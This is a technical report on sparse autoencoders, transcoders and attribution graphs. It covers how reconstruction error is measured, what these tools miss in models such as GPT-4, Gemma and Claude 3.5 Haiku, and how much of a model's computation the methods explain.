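*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, describes OpenAI's largest SAE. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens, using GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its 16 million features were dead, so it had more live features than Anthropic's largest SAE, which was twice the size. An extra term in the loss helped keep the number of dead features low by training them to predict what the live ones missed.

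OpenAI also dropped the sparsity penalty. Its SAEs, called TopK, keep the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, which avoids shrinkage. To confirm this, Gao and colleagues kept the same features active in trained SAEs and recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs trained with a penalty but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. Recalculating them closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage was not the penalty's only drawback.

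Gao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's output in place of the real activations and measured its loss, meaning how badly it predicted the next token. Researchers had usually reported the result of such a swap as a fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. OpenAI's SAE scored 98.2%, but even a poor reconstruction scores well on this metric, because setting the residual stream to zero erases the output of every earlier layer and makes $L_{\text{zero}}$ very large.

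OpenAI preferred to measure reconstruction quality by the compute needed to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 has when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. This was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

### Why a small gap can cost so much

The 98.2% and the 10% describe the same SAE. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model's loss is 2.00, and zeroing the activations raises it to 12.00. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18, which is 9% above the original. Suppose also that loss falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.04$. The compute that would produce a loss of 2.18, as a fraction of the original, is

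$$\left(\frac{2.00}{2.18}\right)^{1/0.04} = \left(\frac{2.00}{2.18}\right)^{25} \approx 0.12$$

Language models improve so slowly as training compute increases that the last small reduction in loss takes most of it, and inserting an SAE can undo that reduction. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted doesn't necessarily have the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, because two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes. The average also doesn't show which predictions became worse.

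Variance explained is a less direct guide to a model's behaviour than loss, but it is still a reasonable guide to progress within one SAE design. When Gao and colleagues made the SAE larger and kept the number of active features fixed, reconstruction error and the damage to predictions fell together along a smooth curve. At the same reconstruction error, however, TopK SAEs did less damage than other designs, so variance explained is a poor way to compare designs.

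A larger SAE would reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4, where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, this fit gives about 24% of the variance unexplained. At $C = 1$, when training the SAE takes as much compute as training GPT-4, it still gives about 15%, though this is a very long extrapolation and the exact number is unreliable. The constant 0.09 implies that 9% would remain unexplained however much compute was used. With the number of active features fixed at 128, another OpenAI fit puts this floor at about 18%. The team hadn't expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain noise, or some structure that sparse features can't capture.

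OpenAI's results suggest that compute would grow somewhat more slowly than the $N^2$ estimate above. For GPT-4, the data an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew only as about $N^{0.65}$, so total compute would grow as about $N^{1.65}$. An 83-fold increase in features would then take about 1,500 times the compute instead of 7,000. Gao and colleagues noted that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since each feature would eventually have almost no data to learn from. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

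All of these figures assume that someone understands the features. OpenAI tested GPT-2 small without that assumption. The team used an automatic method that takes little compute to describe each feature as a set of short word patterns, predicted the features' values from those descriptions, and ran the model on the predictions. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it, but it lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed. The method could express only very simple patterns, so better explanations would recover more, but the test shows that an SAE can reproduce much more of a model's activity than the explanations of its features capture.

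OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, said that the SAE didn't capture all of GPT-4's behaviour. It also said that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, which would be hard even with the improved methods. A billion is about 60 times as many as OpenAI had, and a trillion is about 60,000 times as many. The post added that many features were still difficult to interpret, and that finding features at one point in a model doesn't explain how the model computes or uses them.

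The labs reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Neither knew how many features its model had. OpenAI's highest estimate was at least a thousand times its lowest, and Anthropic declined to give a number.

### Are the figures from 2025 and 2026 better?

*DUNE* reports 85.2% for Gemma 3 270M, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures are higher than Anthropic's 65%, but they aren't evidence of progress, because they come from different models and a single dominant direction inflates the Qwen figure.

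The conditions can vary a lot even within one release, as Google's SAEs show. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to a million, and the target number of active features from 10 to 150. Some of the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream and others the output of an attention or MLP layer. The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the activation they receive. The "full coverage at scale" that Google DeepMind (2025) advertised meant that every model in the family had tools, not that the tools accounted for all of a model's activity.

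The number of active features affects reconstruction most. Reconstructing an activation is easier for an SAE that can use 150 features on every token than for one that can use 10. A larger dictionary also helps, but it can reduce the error without explaining more about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for each possible activation. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about the model, even though its FVU would be zero.

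The formula for FVU also varies. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines it as the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activation. Taken literally, this ignores any error that is the same on every token, because a constant has no variance. The formula given earlier in this report would count such an error.

The choice of text can also change the result considerably. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs specialised in one domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2, whatever the number of active features, and did less damage to the model's predictions. This suggests that a fixed number of features can reproduce more of the model's activity when the text covers a narrower range, which is encouraging for auditing a model in one area. The result doesn't show that the specialised SAEs would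 do as well on ordinary text.

Comparisons are more useful when the model, layer, text and number of active features are the same. Even then, the method with the lower reconstruction error may not be the better stand-in for the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B against a much simpler method, which keeps the most active neurons in each MLP layer and sets the others to zero. On its own, the simpler method had a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average. With one trained linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons, it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than the transcoders did, although it left far more of the variance unexplained. Further corrections reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions. The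 main result also held for other models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Their comparison slightly favours neurons, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone. Google's transcoders also did better than neurons on another test, of how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of unexplained error. Which method covers more of Gemma therefore depends on whether one measures variance, predictions or paths through a graph.

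## What is the "dark matter" that sparse autoencoders miss?

Researchers use "dark matter" for two different things that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss. In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic used it for features so rare that an SAE may never learn them. Later that year, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, used it for an SAE's reconstruction error. The first is measured in number of features and the second in variance, so a model could have a lot of one and very little of the other.

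### Features too rare to find

Olah estimated that Claude has at least 100 times as many features as Anthropic's largest SAE found. The SAE had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which would give the 100-fold difference if each has its own feature. He put the SAE's total at 13 million, so Claude would have at least 1.3 billion features, and he thought the real number was probably higher. A month earlier, OpenAI had published an estimate of billions or trillions for a frontier model.

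Olah made a similar argument about people. Claude had information about him, but Anthropic was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggested that models might have features for memorised material. These might even be the vast majority of features, though he considered them less important because they come up extremely rarely.

Olah compared SAEs to a telescope. Early SAEs found only the most common and important features, as early telescopes showed only the brightest stars, and better SAEs find rarer ones. He thought that without a significant breakthrough, it might be effectively impossible to find features below some level of rarity. He saw the critical question as whether someone could make the method orders of magnitude more efficient, which he didn't rule out but called very uncertain. If no one can, researchers might still study the rarest features indirectly, as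 astronomers study dark matter through its influence on things they can see.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that everything Claude knows about has its own feature. Claude might represent a coffee shop by combining more general features, as in Templeton and colleagues' example of New York City, and would then need far fewer than 1.3 billion features. Another note in Anthropic's July collection gives this some support. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to certain concepts, then checked whether the matching features fired. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure this explained all the gaps in how the features responded.

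Even if Olah is right about the number, the missing features might hardly affect the reconstruction error. Suppose a model has a billion undiscovered features, each active on one token in a billion. On average, one is active per token. If 300 known features are also active, with similar strengths and almost perpendicular directions, the missing one accounts for about 1/301 of the variance, or 0.3%. An SAE that had found 13 million features could then explain over 99% of the variance while missing almost 99% of the features.

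These numbers are invented, but they suggest that features this rare would have to number far more than a billion to explain an error as large as the 35% that Anthropic's SAEs may have left.

Olah didn't think that finding more features would be enough to understand a model. In the same collection, he counted five hurdles that remained after recent progress on superposition, followed by the final challenge of understanding the network. He was fairly optimistic because researchers could work on these hurdles in parallel, whereas superposition had often blocked work that depended on solving it.

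One of the hurdles was interference weights, which are connections between features in the model's weights that are only a side effect of the features sharing neurons. A year later, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called them a central issue in moving from explaining a single response to describing how the model works in general.

### Splitting the reconstruction error into parts

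Engels and colleagues set out to explain the floor OpenAI had found in reconstruction error. If the error consisted only of features the SAE had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary should remove it.

Engels and colleagues assumed that an activation $x$ is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that sparse features can't capture. Feature $i$ has direction $y_i$ and strength $w_i$. If the SAE learns approximate versions of the $m$ most common features, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$, its error is

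$$x-\hat{x} \;=\; \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i\,y_i-\hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\right)$$

The first sum contains the absent features, which the SAE hasn't learned. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ could be noise, or information the model stores in a more complicated form. The paper calls the last sum introduced error, which arises because the SAE gets the direction or strength of its own features slightly wrong.

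Nobody can observe these terms separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation with a linear formula (a fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers). They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

Features missing from the SAE should mostly produce linear error. In the invented model from earlier, the activation is two numbers, one for the language of a request and one for whether the request is harmless. If the SAE has no feature for harmlessness, its error always equals the second number, so a formula that copies that number predicts the error perfectly.

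Introduced error is usually harder to predict this way. Suppose a feature's true strength is 0, 1 or 4, equally often, and the SAE sets any strength below 2 to zero. The errors are then 0, 1 and 0. Because they don't rise or fall steadily with the strength, the best linear formula explains only about 8% of their variance.

The main experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs that Google had released for it. The team ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit the formulas and the rest to test them.

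A linear formula predicted about half of the error vector. The share ranged from 30% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. If the formula were only correcting for shrinkage, the two would point in almost the same direction, with a similarity near 1.

The size of the error was even more predictable than its direction. The paper's summary figure is that the activation predicts over 90% of the error's size, and the results for individual SAEs ranged from 86% to 95%. In all but the first few layers, the activation predicted the size much better than simpler clues did, such as the token's identity or the number of active features.

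We would expect this if the error consists largely of missing features with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose an SAE lacks an earthquake feature that always has strength 3 when active and a bridge feature that always has strength 2. The squared size of the error is 9 when only earthquakes come up, 4 when only bridges do, and 13 when both do. A linear formula can predict this squared size exactly by adding 9 for earthquakes and 4 for bridges. Real features vary in strength, which makes the prediction less accurate.

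Predicting the error doesn't mean understanding it. The formula mixes all 3,584 numbers in the activation, and its output is no easier for a person to interpret than the error itself.

### Would larger dictionaries close the gap?

A larger dictionary reduces the linear error but, at layer 20, leaves the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If $R^2$ is the share of the error that the linear formula predicts, the nonlinear error as a fraction of the activation's total variance is roughly

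$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx \mathrm{FVU}\times\left(1-R^2\right)$$

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with about 60 active features per token. The larger SAEs left less total error, but a linear formula could predict a smaller share of it. These two changes almost exactly cancelled, so the nonlinear error, which the formula can't predict, stayed nearly constant. For example, if an SAE leaves 24% of the variance unexplained and the formula can predict half of that, the nonlinear error is 12%. If a larger SAE leaves 16% unexplained and the nonlinear error is still 12%, the formula can predict only a quarter of the remaining error.

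The team fitted a curve to the total error, consisting of a power law in the size of the dictionary plus a constant. They fitted a flat line to the nonlinear error. The curve levelled off above the flat line, which divides the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | How the fits identify it | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Current error above the level where the curve flattens | Shrinks towards zero |
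| Remaining linear error | Gap between that level and the flat line | Remains |
| Nonlinear error | Everything below the flat line | Remains |

If these fits hold, larger dictionaries would find more features but would never reconstruct layer 20 completely. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the nonlinear error but makes each activation harder to interpret.

The limit may be less strict elsewhere. At two other layers of Gemma 2 9B and two layers of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. Google had released fewer SAEs for those layers, so the team was less sure of this result. The fits also assume that the trend continues for dictionaries much larger than any the team tested.

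Larger SAEs also mostly do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. On individual tokens, as on average, the linear part of the error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. An average such as 80% of variance explained can therefore hide passages on which the SAE does much worse, and a larger SAE will probably do badly on them too.

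The team also tried to improve the reconstruction without enlarging the dictionary. An SAE's encoder chooses features in a single quick step, which may not give the best combination, so the researchers kept the learned directions and chose the features for each activation with a slower search called gradient pursuit. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. So if the nonlinear error comes from flaws in the SAE, most of those flaws are probably in the learned directions rather than in the encoder.

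### Does the model use what the SAE misses?

An SAE's error matters more to an auditor if the model relies on the missing information. Engels and colleagues tested whether Gemma does by running it on the SAE's reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the model does use information in the nonlinear error.

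This doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains missing concepts. Adding the error back would also improve the predictions if the SAE had only given a known feature the wrong strength.

An earlier experiment on GPT-2 small found that SAE errors do surprisingly large damage to the model's predictions. It compared each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, on average. Shrinkage didn't explain the difference. The build-up of errors over many tokens didn't either, since the difference remained when only one token had an error. Many reconstructions did no more damage than the random points, while others did far more.

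The result depends on how the random point is chosen. Engels and colleagues note that the gap disappeared in later work that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. A plausible reason is that most random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little role in the model's computation, so moving along them has little effect. Differences between real activations point in directions that the model uses. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other meaningful changes of the same size. Missing concepts and misjudged features would both have this effect.

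A grammatical task in Gemma 2 2B gives more specific evidence. After "The girl that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girl", not "assistants". At the word "hate", researchers replaced the SAE's error with its average over many prompts in every layer except the final two. The model's preference for the correct verb fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's preference and 0 is the preference when every feature and error is fixed at its average.

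The researchers then restored some SAE features in later layers to their original values, while keeping the errors at their averages. Restoring only the main feature for plural subjects, in layer 18, had no effect. Restoring 25 features in that layer raised the score to as much as 0.6, and restoring 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to about 0.8. Restoring as few as three features in each of layers 16 to 21 repaired the damage completely.

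So the model needed the errors to compute features that SAEs in later layers did find. The researchers suspected cross-layer superposition, because an SAE for one layer might miss a partly computed feature that an SAE for a later layer finds easily. If so, the feature is missing only from the earlier SAEs. The experiment couldn't rule out that the errors also contained features no SAE had learned.

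One objection was that the errors might carry no useful information. Removing them could produce activations unlike those the model normally processes, causing later layers to malfunction. But when the researchers replaced an error with the corresponding error from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa, the model shifted towards the verb form that fit the other sentence. This is hard to explain unless the error contains some information about the subject. The critic agreed that this result weakened the objection, but he thought removing errors might both discard information and disrupt later layers.

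The evidence comes from only one grammatical task, and from the roughly one-third of the original prompts on which the model already strongly preferred the correct verb. Models can also compensate for damage to one component by using others, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. The researchers didn't separate linear from nonlinear error, so we can't tell which carried the information.

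### Missing concepts or artefacts of the tool?

The existing experiments don't support a single explanation of the error. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possibilities. Researchers might be bad at training SAEs, or each token might need more active features. Part of the activation might be dense or otherwise hard for an SAE to learn. The assumptions behind SAEs might also be wrong on some level.

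Engels and colleagues conclude that linear error is mostly absent features and dense content, and that nonlinear error is mostly mistakes introduced by the SAE. To check whether their method could distinguish these, they built artificial activations from known SAE features. They added controlled amounts of noise to the activations to represent dense content, and to the reconstructions to represent introduced error. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. The method did not work on artificial activations made from random directions, so it depends on real activations being similar to sums of SAE features.

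They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. If the linear part contains features the original SAE missed and the nonlinear part doesn't, an SAE should learn much more from the linear part. The difference was in the expected direction but small. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Features learned from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability.

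These results support the paper's conclusion less strongly than they may seem to. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error explained 41% of that error's variance, and its features were almost as interpretable as those from the linear error. Either the nonlinear error contains much that the original SAE should have found, or SAEs can extract fairly interpretable features from their own mistakes. The second would be a problem for the whole method, because researchers often treat interpretable features as a sign that an SAE has found something real.

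Some of the error may also come from assuming that every feature is a single direction. Days of the week, for instance, might lie on a curve, with midnight on Tuesday represented between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah discussed this case in Anthropic's July 2024 notes and suspected that the apparent noise around such a curve may be essential, because it helps the model tell nearby points apart. If so, an SAE that captured only the curve's general shape would leave information the model needs in its error. Olah thought interpretability research could adapt to such features with little change, provided that features still combine by addition.

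Both readings are probably partly right. Some of the error is almost certainly missing concepts, since larger SAEs keep finding new features and Anthropic's largest lacked features for about 40% of London's boroughs. Some of it is probably the SAE's own inaccuracy, but the evidence for how much is weak and comes mostly from one layer of one model. Such inaccuracy would also be a problem for audits, because an auditor can't fully trust even the features the SAE has found if the SAE represents them inaccurately.

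*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. When training compute is limited, the reconstruction error can stop improving while the SAEs' feature directions are still hardly more alike than expected by chance. Which concepts an SAE misses may therefore depend partly on its random starting point, and we couldn't detect this from its reconstruction error.

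## How much of a model's computation do attribution graphs show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not what caused them or what they affect. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and tested it mostly on 18L, a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024.

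The introductory example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". Haiku might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer would be the same either way, so we can only tell which happened by looking inside the model.

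### Replacing the MLP layers

The neurons between two SAE features are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on the other depends on what else is active and is hard to trace. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, with sparse features in place of the neurons.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, in which a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

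$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP's output by adding up what the features in this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers:

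$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is a single list of everything feature $i$ writes to any layer, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

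Letting features write to several layers makes attribution graphs easier to read. Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders show this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to features in layer 1.

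Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The error was almost twice as large on the more capable model, even with three times as many features. Neither figure is comparable to the 35% that Anthropic's SAEs may have missed in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs and the SAEs reconstructed the residual stream.

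Small errors in each layer can still add up to a large error in the output. To measure this, the team replaced the output of every MLP layer in 18L with the CLT's output and left the attention layers unchanged. They call the result the replacement model. This is a hard test for the CLT because it was trained on the original model's activations, but here it receives activations that errors in earlier layers have already changed.

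The replacement model's most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of the prompts. To filter out boring cases, the team had kept only prompts on which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, since many words are easy to predict.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar build-up of errors in a vision model. Performance stayed close to normal when cross-layer transcoders replaced only the late MLP layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

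### Filling the gaps with error nodes

A replacement model that often gives different answers from the original can't explain the original's answers. Anthropic therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. This model corrects the CLT's errors by adding a fixed term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. It also fixes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run.

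The local replacement model matches the original model's activations and output exactly, but this doesn't show how good the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error terms absorb whatever the CLT fails to capture. Even a CLT that had learned nothing would produce an exact match, because the error terms would then contain every MLP's entire output.

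An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

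Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features. For each layer $\ell$ that the source writes to, $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how its contribution travels through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns to the target's position. The target's encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$ determine how much that contribution changes the target's input. Because everything nonlinear between the two features is fixed, the target's total input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

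Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst who traces an answer back to one can't go any further. The analyst also can't tell from the node itself what it represents. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

### Reducing the graph to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each node influences the output along every possible path. They replace all edge weights with their absolute values and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting table of weights, the total influence of each node on every other is

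$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $M^2$ covers paths two edges long, $M^3$ covers paths three edges long, and so on. By default, the team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people simplify it further by hand. They label the features and group related ones into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, a feature for law and government in Texas belongs to the "Texas" supernode, because only its connection to Texas matters here. The team tried several ways of grouping features automatically, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

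In the finished diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so according to the graph, the answer depends on both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

### Testing the diagram on Haiku

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its account of Haiku is only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Haiku then named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

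They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that aren't U.S. states also worked, but sometimes required stronger activations.

Parts of these tests can't fail, because the method holds the MLP outputs at precalculated values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects on features before that layer therefore always agree with the graph. Only the later effects and the change in the model's answer provide independent evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative values instead of turning them off. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

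The Sacramento result is still good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, since memorising the sentence about Dallas wouldn't explain it. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the answer normally depends on the two-step route and how much on the shortcut.

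According to *ADAG*, other researchers have found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. So the finding isn't unique to Claude, though in both cases people interpreted the graphs by hand.

### Scoring a graph

Anthropic scores each graph in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes with more weight on the influential ones.

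Suppose an output gets 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature, in turn, gets 0.6 of its input from the prompt and 0.4 from another error node. The replacement score is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.7, which is its influence on the output:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66$$

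Features account for most of the input at every step, but they leave more than half of the answer's origin unexplained. The difference between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the number of steps. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and the rest from errors, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

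This is one reason CLTs do better than separate transcoders for each layer. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, 18L completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Using a CLT instead of separate transcoders raised the graph's replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, while its completeness score barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80. On another prompt, the CLT shortened the average path between prompt and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

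Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes then count as errors. These are the results for a graph of 18L completing an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to understand explains less of the model's computation than a larger one. The simplified diagrams in Anthropic's papers leave out still more. The team deliberately didn't score these diagrams, partly because they omit many necessary but boring features, such as those that represent that a prompt is about arithmetic.

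An independent open-source implementation, *CLT-Forge* (2026), reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than in the "telephone" example, even though *CLT-Forge*'s CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance, less than Anthropic's did on 18L. The models are different, and the prompts probably matter too, since *CLT-Forge* illustrates its graphs with 'The opposite of "large" is', a much simpler task than continuing a patent document.

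Like variance explained, neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", although they said this was difficult to quantify precisely. They chose which prompts to try, so the figure doesn't measure what share of Haiku's everyday behaviour the method could explain.

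The paper says that even in its successful published cases, the discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It calls these cases a biased sample, because their selection was shaped by what the tools can detect, and presents them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts.

In one of these cases, Haiku ended a line of a poem with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing the planned word changed how the line ended, so Haiku had considered its rhyme in advance. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the other rhymes or the CLT had no features for the planned words.

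Even when the method works, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, though they can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes. Follow-up experiments add to that time. *ADAG* and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) both try to automate the grouping and labelling of features. This would let researchers study many more prompts, but it wouldn't recover anything hidden in the error nodes.

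### Where the method fails

One failure involved a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated them, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They weren't surprised, since the prompt was unlike the CLT's training data. This is a problem for auditors, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

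The method can also miss a mechanism that depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, so Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan. The graph shows only active features, so it leaves out the key step, which is that the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found this step by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. That works if the analyst already suspects which comparison will be informative. Otherwise, the analyst has tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

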